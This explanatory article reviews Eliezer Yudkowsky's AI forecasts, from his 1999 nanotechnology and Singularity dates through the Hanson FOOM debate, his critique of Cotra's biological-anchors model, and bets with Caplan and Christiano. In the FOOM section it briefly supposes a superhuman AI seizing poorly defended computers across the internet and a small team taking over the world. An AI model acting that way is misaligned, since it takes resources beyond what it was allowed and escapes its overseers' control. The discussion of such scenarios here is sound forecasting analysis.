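# Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI forecasts and the debate over deferring to him

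## Who Yudkowsky is and what he forecast between 1999 and 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He is self-taught and never attended university. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first aim was to build an AI that could make itself smarter than people. He soon realised that such a system could be very hard to control and might be deadly, and he turned to making AI safe, according to Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. He later became more pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced in a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's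 new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Someone who cannot judge Yudkowsky's arguments may want to know how his earlier forecasts turned out. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected a number of bad ones. He calls the selection cherry-picked and says a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. Three of Garfinkel's examples date from 1999 to 2008, and the original texts sometimes differ from his summaries.

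Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though forecasters define the threshold differently. The young Yudkowsky mostly wrote about "the Singularity", by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human. A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone like these will arrive, and the useful ones give probabilities by date. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, and calibration is how closely credences match results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred claims they hold at 90% come true. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, which could take hours or decades. Yudkowsky seldom put numbers on his early forecasts, so nobody can compute his calibration from them, and readers can only judge how much the outcome should have surprised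 him.

### Nanotechnology "no later than 2010"

The oldest of the three forecasts concerns nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, which Garfinkel quotes at length, Yudkowsky expected it to arrive suddenly, and wrote that "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He cited recent laboratory advances. Scientists could already produce any DNA sequence they liked and turn it into a protein, and atomic force probes could place single atoms and had just formed chemical bonds. On this view, little was missing except a design. If somebody in the future could send back just 100K of data, he wrote, that would be enough to describe a protein able to make the first such device, and nanotechnology would follow "overnight". He remembered a graph with a date of around 2035 for atomic-scale manipulation, but discounted it because it was older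 than the scanning tunnelling microscope. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised nanotechnology, was by then predicting 2013.

He also thought the technology would be lethal, and spoke of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of something powerful enough to destroy the planet. He believed civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out, and his best guess was that one of these would happen in his own time.

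In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned this forecast into a schedule, writing that people should aim to have a "seed AI" by 2010 and preferably by 2005. A seed AI starts out dumber than a human, redesigns itself to be a little smarter, and repeats the step with the intelligence it has gained. Yudkowsky also included a hedge that Garfinkel's post omits. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for getting there before more destructive technologies did, and he thought it "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly.

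Nobody has yet built such machines, so the 2010 date was wrong. The claim about misuse can't be tested without the technology, and it would be unfair to count it as a second miss. In hindsight, the worst mistake looks like the inference that because the components worked in a laboratory, the whole technology was about a decade off. This treated the hard part in between as one clever design that somebody would soon find.

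### Superhuman AI from his own team

In the 1999 plan, Yudkowsky called a true mind "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding, and he wanted open-source volunteers and a new industry to share the work. By 2001 he had reversed this view. Garfinkel quotes him as expecting his team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

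A correspondent recalled that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had once been 2035 and then 2025, and asked why it was now 2008. Yudkowsky (2001) gave four reasons in an email headed *Re: What's in store for 2008?* First, he had stopped picturing the Singularity as the work of the whole human race, because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. Second, he had cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude. He reasoned that neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast chip could do one step after another. Third, nanotechnology had moved faster than he expected. Fourth, he had begun to ask himself when he would need to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity.

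That last answer is about planning and makes the forecast less clear. Yudkowsky said elsewhere that he had a "target date" rather than a projection, and that 2005 was achievable if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. But he also explained that he got the range of 2005 to 2020 by taking his real guess, around 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outwards until a date beyond them no longer seemed very likely. So the range was a forecast, and the Singularity did not happen within it even though he had deliberately widened it. In the email he called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

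The work produced little. The institute announced a programming language, Flare, intended to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Yudkowsky wrote a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and then a theory of general intelligence. In 2005 he was still describing the few brilliant people who would be needed for a successor to that theory. Garfinkel knows of no promising later research that builds on the design document, though he says he only skimmed it. By the end of 2020 neither the institute nor anyone else had built an AI that surpassed human level.

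### The objection from his youth

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished the nanotechnology essay and twenty-one when he wrote the email. Few people would want their present work judged by what they believed at that age. He has also publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2003, and has asked readers to treat his earliest writing as the work of a different person with the same name.

Garfinkel concedes that the nanotechnology example may be unfair but gives several reasons for keeping it. The old belief closely resembles the present one, since both assign an unusually high probability to near-term doom from an emerging technology. Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and belonged to the community that discussed it, and nobody seems to know when he dropped the belief. Garfinkel also thinks that twenty is not all that young, because people's style of thought in their early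 twenties tends to persist even as its quality improves. He responds to the disavowal by saying that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explains why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger of misaligned AI but, as far as Garfinkel can recall, doesn't address overconfidence about dates or about the value of his own insights.

The argument from persistence of style is weak on its own, since many people become more careful after a public failure, but Yudkowsky's later writing strengthens it. By December 2008 he had completely changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would be safe, but his view of how easily one might come about had changed rather little. He still held, as in the 2001 email, that the brain's parallelism mostly makes up for its slow neurons, and that a mind therefore needs far less hardware than the brain suggests. He also still imagined that made-to-order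 proteins could lead quickly to nanotechnology.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

At twenty-nine, Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from June 2011. Yudkowsky claimed that at some point there would be "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called "FOOM". He meant that a single AI would surpass everything else on Earth within weeks or hours, probably gaining full-scale nanotechnology in the process.

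Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI's improvements would feed back into its ability to make more. If a mind of fixed ability improves a technology at a constant rate *m*, progress after time *t* is *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If the gains feed back into the rate of progress, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and *y* grows as e^(*mt*), like compound interest. Human researchers had already produced roughly exponential progress with brains that stayed the same, so Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd for the curve to keep its shape once the improving computers did the research themselves. He expected progress either to stop, because each improvement yielded too little to produce the next, or to accelerate explosively. A gradual takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also thought a jump could come from an AI seizing poorly defended computers across the internet,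 or from a few changes of design, which the small anatomical difference between chimpanzees and humans suggested might matter enormously.

Hanson answered that dozens of factors develop together in an economy, and the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Anyone who models only two factors that speed each other up, and leaves out diminishing returns, can get infinite growth. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s while building tools to help them build better tools. Engelbart foresaw a great deal about modern computing, but his team never came close to displacing anybody. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could measure how strongly one improvement in an AI would feed the next, and the equations give opposite results depending on that number. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, saying that nobody could predict the trajectory quantitatively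 and that he would stick to qualitative predictions.

Yudkowsky was more specific about who would build advanced AI and with what resources. In a 2008 comment he suspected that one could build a mind of roughly human ability on a desktop computer of the day, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", though he called this a rough eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it. His best-known image, of a team that goes down to the basement with some deep new insights and comes up with "a brain in a box", dates from the live debate of 2011. Garfinkel places it in the 2008 exchange, but the error matters little because Yudkowsky was already writing in 2008 that "a small pool of programmer-teachers", and later a large stock of electronic data, would be enough to teach an AI.

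In his main text, Garfinkel attributes to Yudkowsky a claim about economic output that Yudkowsky never quite made. He reports Yudkowsky as suggesting, when pressed, that once an AI had nanotechnology, output could plausibly rise by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week. The figure came from Hanson, who guessed in their debate that Yudkowsky's scenario implied growth of that size in an AI's "capability". Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", unless one meant the tail end after nanotechnology. He proposed some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, two to six orders of magnitude from there to nanotechnology, and then "some more". Yudkowsky had just been talking about the speed of cognitive work, and Hanson explained only later in the thread that he meant something like economic product. Garfinkel gives Yudkowsky's reply only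 in a footnote, where he adds that the figure may not have been a considered estimate and, rightly, that even ten orders with a delay would be an extreme forecast.

### How the debate has aged

Yudkowsky believes that events have supported his views more than Hanson's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the predictions from their debate that can now be checked, gives Hanson a slight edge overall, though the verdict depends heavily on which claims one counts.

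Yudkowsky forecast the role of computing power badly. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program written to run on graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network than before. From then until 2020, according to the same review, the computation used in training runs doubled every six months, and nearly every advance relied on that growth. Hanson had said in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously", which describes the following decade well. Yudkowsky can still say that his desktop estimate concerned what an excellent designer could do and that today's methods are wasteful, and nobody has refuted that. But the estimate was a poor guide to how AI would arrive, and the role of computing power came up again in 2021 when he attacked Ajeya Cotra's timeline model.

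The record on data is more mixed, and Hanson made mistakes too. He held that minds owe more to accumulated content than to clever architecture, and he praised Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. Hanson called its knowledge base one of "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". Yudkowsky was right to reply that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge and that he would not fear it on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson also predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Zack Davis, commenting under Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), observed that large language models seem to have falsified this. These models need vast amounts of text, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest, but they learn from raw text with a general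 method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky did not foresee this method either. In 2008, his example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, a way of representing causes and probabilities, and today's leading systems are not built around it.

Yudkowsky also expected AI projects to gain little from one another's work. He thought that if two AIs of the same design each formed a concept of an apple, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other industries, and sharing to become easy. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson clearly right on this point. Most of the field settled on one architecture, the transformer, so an improvement made for one purpose helps with many others, and engineers can sometimes merge two related networks by averaging their numerical weights. This matters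 to the main dispute because a team will struggle to get far ahead of rivals who can copy its advances.

So far no team has left its competitors behind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the risk from AI seriously, commented on Jotto999's post in 2022 that AI projects had become "billion-dollar affairs" and that many laboratories had approaches of roughly equal merit. He thought it was, if anything, even less likely than it had seemed in 2008 that nine people would take over the world with AI. Oliver Habryka objected that OpenAI had only about thirty staff when it released the language model GPT-2 and perhaps sixty for GPT-3, and that very small teams often beat enormous ones in software. Ten months later Davis counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected many small groups to stay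 less than a year behind the frontier. In 2026 several large companies compete at the frontier, all with computing budgets too large for a small team.

Yudkowsky did much better than Hanson on whether AI would matter soon and what form it would take. Hanson thought it slightly more likely that simulations of scanned human brains would arrive before hand-written AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judges this less likely now, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano is harsher about Hanson's timeline of some 300 years. Hanson had asked specialists how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and one of them, Melanie Mitchell, said 5% for reasoning by analogy. In his comments under Jotto999's post, Christiano reports that he gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell used, and it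 failed only one. He thinks Yudkowsky clearly won on general optimism about AI and looks unusually good on the importance of general methods over engineering for each separate domain. He also thinks that some equally important claims of Yudkowsky's look quite bad, especially the one about a small team. Christiano's mixed verdict seems the fairest reading of the debate, although Davis warned in the same thread that deciding afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is far too subjective to count as a forecasting record.

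The speed of takeoff is still an open question. Yudkowsky thought he saw a preview of takeoff in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate, because a fairly simple design had passed centuries of human expertise in days without a library of content from elsewhere. He granted that events had been more extreme than he expected. The example does show that a machine can pass through the range of human ability quickly. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, the program did not redesign itself, and it ran on specialised chips from Google, DeepMind's parent company.

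More recently he has said that AI turned out to need less architectural complexity than he thought, and that he can now imagine systems reaching human level and somewhat beyond through scale alone, without the self-rewriting he had told Hanson would be necessary. This weakens his original mechanism but not his conclusion, since a feedback loop could still begin once AI does the work of AI researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues assume a similar loop in their forecast *AI 2027*. As Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes the forecast, AI agents first double the pace of research and eventually raise it to a hundred times its present speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates what follows once AI can replace every researcher at a company with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking thirty times faster than a person. It finds an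 intermediate result, a significant extra acceleration, but cautions that guesswork significantly influences this result. Yudkowsky had also allowed for a slower takeoff, writing in 2008 that his core argument did not need one lasting a week and that two years would do.

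## The 2021 dispute over Cotra's biological anchors

In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer could run a mind, but he had no real numbers to support this. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation AGI would need. She posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment, warned that the estimates were "very much in flux", and asked people not to share the main graphs on social media. The report still became the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. Yudkowsky attacked it, explaining at length why he thinks nobody can predict when AGI will arrive this way.

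Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This isn't quite the same as AGI, but Yudkowsky and later reviewers mostly treated them as the same. She asked more narrowly when some project could afford to train a single such model with methods like those of 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides her answer into how much computation the training would take and when anyone could pay for it.

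### How the model works

Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23. Nobody knew how much transformative AI would take, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into "training" the human brain, the one general intelligence known to exist. Because that question has several interpretations, she used six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

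| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network has the brain's processing power but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
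| Neural network, medium horizon | Useful feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Useful feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. That anchor also implied that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, already had a substantial chance of being transformative.

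Each neural-network anchor calculates training compute as *C* = *f* × *n* × *h*. The first term, *f*, is the FLOP a model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much data as a person handles in a second. The second, *n*, is the number of training updates. The horizon, *h*, is the number of subjective seconds before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Yudkowsky quotes the report's figures of about 10^16 for *f* and 10^13 for *n*. With a horizon of one day, or roughly 10^5 seconds, the product is 10^34 FLOP, a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

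To work out when a project could afford this, she extrapolated three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen roughly a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The model's forecast is the year when the effective compute a project can buy reaches the amount it needs.

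Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed is a probability distribution, so her forecast of the date is one too. *Biological Anchors* (2022), by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

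### Yudkowsky's critique

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method. The essay is a series of imagined conversations, the first set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec. The fictional Moravec studies the retina, estimates that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, extends a graph of computing power, and predicts strong AI around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but strong AI didn't follow.

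Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on the hardware available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware AGI would require at any given level of knowledge. People can graph the first, but the second is much harder to graph, and he says we know almost nothing about the third. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were guaranteed to be true, nobody could derive a date from it without knowing today's minimum.

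Cotra used the brain to estimate that missing quantity. Yudkowsky replied that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see the absurdity because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they would find comparing computation just as absurd if they knew how brains and future AIs use computation.

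He next argued that Cotra's estimate was too high because researchers would find a better method than the one she assumed. He recalled that around 2006 somebody on the internet estimated that evolution had used some 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and inferred that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky dismissed the figure at the time as ridiculously large. He didn't know which method would beat blind evolutionary search, but he was sure that one would, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the most efficient route. He likewise expected the makers of AGI to get there "via some route that you don't know how to take", rather than by running Cotra's imagined training process a little more efficiently, at least if AGI arrived as late as 2040. If it arrived in 2025, the route might be a familiar one, but her model would be wrong anyway.

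Cotra's model did account for better algorithms, which she assumed would halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this rate against history. At that rate, algorithms would have become about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers could have reproduced any AI achievement of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing power. He didn't believe this, since in 2006 nobody could usefully train a neural network more than a few layers deep. He added that even a fairly small change within deep learning would make her calculation obsolete if it reduced the computation required by more than half in two years. His example was the mixture of experts, a way of training smaller networks in pieces and combining them. He didn't expect it to succeed, but developers have since built many large models this way.

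He also guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network and trained with the methods of the day, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. While writing, he recognised that this was a problem for his argument. If the design can't reach human level at all, Cotra's estimate isn't an upper limit on the compute needed for AGI, and he can't call it a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky conceded that the objection had "some justice" and split his claim in two, arguing that the biological calculation is very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive and, separately, that Cotra's dates were too late on his own model.

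Yudkowsky gave no dates of his own. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his intuitions, and admitted only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Alexander had to look for a hint in a bet about 2030 that Yudkowsky had made, not wholly seriously, at even odds with the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky did mention his youthful forecast from 1999 that a self-improving AI would most realistically surpass humanity in 2020, but he now says that the right answer in 1999 was "I don't know".

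Humbali, a character in the essay, argues that anyone unsure of an early date should move towards Cotra's later and wider distribution. Yudkowsky replies that a wider distribution is not always more modest. Someone whose median is 50,000 years away has a very wide distribution, but is also about 99% confident that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Yudkowsky's point is correct and applies to anyone who treats a late date as the cautious default. It doesn't show that his own earlier median was well founded, and readers in 2021 couldn't check that median because he declined to state it.

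### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied on 23 December 2021 that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She had discussed new paradigms in the report, and argued that by the time anyone could afford to train a giant model by brute force, somebody would probably have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. Karnofsky therefore read the model as a soft upper limit on the date, not a precise estimate. He thought something not too far from the GPT design was a strong contender to work, given decades of further invention.

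He is right that Yudkowsky's imagined opponents claim more than Cotra did. But Cotra also wrote that her probabilities were most reasonably read as a rough central estimate, because reasons to expect delay offset the chance that people would find routes needing less computation. Yudkowsky had asked why errors in the two directions should cancel, and Cotra's answer rested largely on judgement.

Karnofsky's answer about the 20 watts was better. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, and if it had begun to see and recognise speech as its power use approached the brain's. AI does have that kind of record with computation. He also played down Yudkowsky's appeal to Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Past forecasts fitted the rule only loosely, and some people who had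 used Cotra's model got medians of fifteen years or less.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI timelines, wrote the highest-scoring comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that AI progress depends on computation, human research effort and time. He said computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so forecasters should model computation most carefully. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had shown that hardware isn't the only input, but had blurred this with the much stronger claim that it isn't the dominant one.

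Other commenters undermined Yudkowsky's historical example. Paul Christiano traced the 2010 date to a passage about hardware, in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach that level by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo found a forecast in Moravec's 1988 book of human equivalence in forty years, which means 2028. If Moravec meant 2028, the essay's opening example of a failed biological forecast had not yet failed, and the forecast looks rather good today.

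The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy defended a point close to Yudkowsky's, asking whether anyone believed that an old chess-style search could match DeepMind's AlphaGo just by having more computing power. Christiano offered figures from computer chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about fifty times less computation than the winner, while modern hardware supplied well over a thousand times more. By this measure hardware mattered more, but algorithms look far more important if the target is the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach it however much computation they used. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether the target is past or current performance, and Cotra's forecast was very sensitive to that choice.

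### What the growth figures show

Alexander reviewed the forecast again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a report card that John Crox had published the year before. The report card assessed a successor to Cotra's model that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. He estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, and simulated how long crossing that gap would take. According to Alexander, this version brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

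Crox compared the assumed growth rates with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, so they roughly foresaw the huge build-out of data centres. But they had expected effective compute, which combines raw computation with algorithmic progress, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Raw training computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithms improved by a factor of about 3, compared with the 1.3 they had assumed.

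Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, which measured how much computation researchers needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. It found that the amount halved every sixteen months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy targets and hard ones, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra had openly said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

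A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, crossing that distance takes 12 / log10(*g*) years:

- At 3.6 times a year, log10(*g*) is 0.556 and the crossing takes about 21.6 years.
- At 10.7 times a year, log10(*g*) is 1.029 and it takes about 11.7 years.

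Starting from 2020, those rates lead to about 2042 and 2032. Correcting only the algorithm figure gives about 2033, so most of the error comes from that figure. The 2042 date is earlier than Cotra's 2052 partly because she assumed slower growth after 2025, when her rates multiply to only about 2.5 times a year.

With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Alexander attributes this date to the corrected growth rates, but it also comes from a second change by Crox, who took evidence that AI could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks as a sign that AGI needs less computation than Davidson had supposed. Nobody yet knows how much computation AGI takes, so nobody can say whether the biological anchors were right. Alexander can't tell whether Cotra's weighted average came out plausible because her method works or because she was lucky.

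The growth figures do show that her stated uncertainty was too narrow. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had pointed out one cause in a 2022 review. Cotra entered the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress as fixed values instead of ranges.

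### Whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm arrived

Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AGI before 2050, but that the new paradigm he predicted has yet to appear. Alexander reads the critique as claiming that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better while they waited. The essay supports this reading, since Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might arrive by a familiar route in 2025. Slow progress within deep learning would still have counted against the claim. Yudkowsky deserves credit for getting the direction right, though less than if he had correctly predicted a date.

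Alexander gives Yudkowsky too little credit on algorithms. He praises an anonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, and Hobbhahn for noticing the weak parameter, but Yudkowsky had criticized the same number in his comparison with 2006. Yudkowsky had said the calculation would become obsolete if the compute needed halved in less than two years. With algorithms improving threefold each year, it halves in under eight months. But he was wrong to tell forecasters to throw the model away, because they could put a new number into it and get a useful answer.

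Reasoning models are the best candidate for the missing paradigm. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train language models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models use much more computation when they run. Alexander notes that the length of tasks AI can complete began to grow faster around then, but he doesn't think the change amounts to the break Yudkowsky predicted.

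By Yudkowsky's own standards, the answer is mixed. In his history of the field, a new paradigm changes how AI uses computing power, and reasoning models do move some of it from training to use. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) adds some support for his guess about GPT, suggesting that GPT-5 probably didn't rest on a much better pretrained model and that OpenAI may see weak returns from further pretraining compared with reinforcement learning. But a reasoning model is still a large neural network that developers train by gradient descent, adjusting its parameters step by step, as Cotra had in mind. Yudkowsky had expected her parameters to be "wildly inapplicable" to the first AGI, which he thought might not even be entirely a neural network. Reasoning models are much closer to what he described as a small shift within deep learning than to that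 kind of AGI.

Forecasters have kept about half of the method Yudkowsky attacked. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, still calculates in effective compute in its 2026 model. But to estimate how much of it an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, the group uses the length of coding tasks that existing systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, instead of a comparison with the brain.

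## Bets with Caplan and Christiano, and what he has said about dates

In 2021 Yudkowsky declined to name years, but in January 2017 he had made a small bet with Bryan Caplan on whether AI would end the world by 2030. In November 2021 he gave Paul Christiano a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date. He has since made few other forecasts that anyone can score.

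### The bet with Caplan

Caplan published the terms on the blog EconLog. He paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect after an extinction. If unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

Let *p* be Yudkowsky's credence that he will win. Ignoring interest, he gains $100 and expects to pay back $200 × (1 − *p*), so he breaks even at *p* = 50%. Accepting the bet therefore looks like a sign that he thought doom by 2030 at least as likely as not. But thirteen years separate the two payments, and money doubles in thirteen years at a real interest rate of about 5.5%. For someone who discounts later money at a rate *r*, the break-even point is

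*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

At 3% a year this gives 27%, and at 5.5% it gives roughly zero.

The bet doesn't support even these lower figures, because Yudkowsky wouldn't have to repay a bank after an extinction either. Whether he put doom at 1% or 90%, taking Caplan's $100 in 2017 was a better deal than a bank loan only if the bank would have charged him a real rate above 5.5%. Caplan himself called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought higher rates highly unlikely, but still vastly more likely than the end of the world.

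Yudkowsky explained the bet in a comment under the announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol at Go and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit this by getting Caplan to bet on humanity's survival. He warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for. That suggests he had an intuition of early danger, though nobody can turn it into a probability. With the AlphaGo bet, he clearly underestimated an AI system, as did the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, who had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

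The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and concluded that only the public debate around it made it more than a loan. Other commenters thought the sum trivial next to Yudkowsky's income over thirteen years, or doubted that both men would remember to settle. One pointed out that it is hard to infer beliefs from a bet that one side openly wants to lose. These objections are right that the money reveals little about Yudkowsky's beliefs. But he also risked some reputation, because people will hold the bet against him if he loses, and nobody will be alive to credit him if he wins. That is modest evidence that he took an early date seriously.

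A commenter called "entirelyuseless" described an older bet with more lopsided terms. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if he gives that outcome a 1% chance. The bet has no deadline, so it concerns how deadly such an AI would be, not when it might arrive.

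*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, in which Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 on the same terms in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years takes a real interest rate of more than 19%. Someone who discounts later money at 3% would now need a credence of about 44% in doom by then to break even, so Colbourn's acceptance is better evidence of what he believes than Yudkowsky's was. But many people can borrow at lower rates, and Caplan remarks that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom by a particular date, but it has less force against someone who is sure about the danger and unsure about the year, because that person may well live to face the debt.

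### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Yudkowsky and Christiano chose it for their bet after a long argument about AI takeoff, in which they struggled to find any near-term event they disagreed about.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put an 8% chance on an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad reaching its gold-medal standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" after less thought, and Christiano treated this as 16%. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

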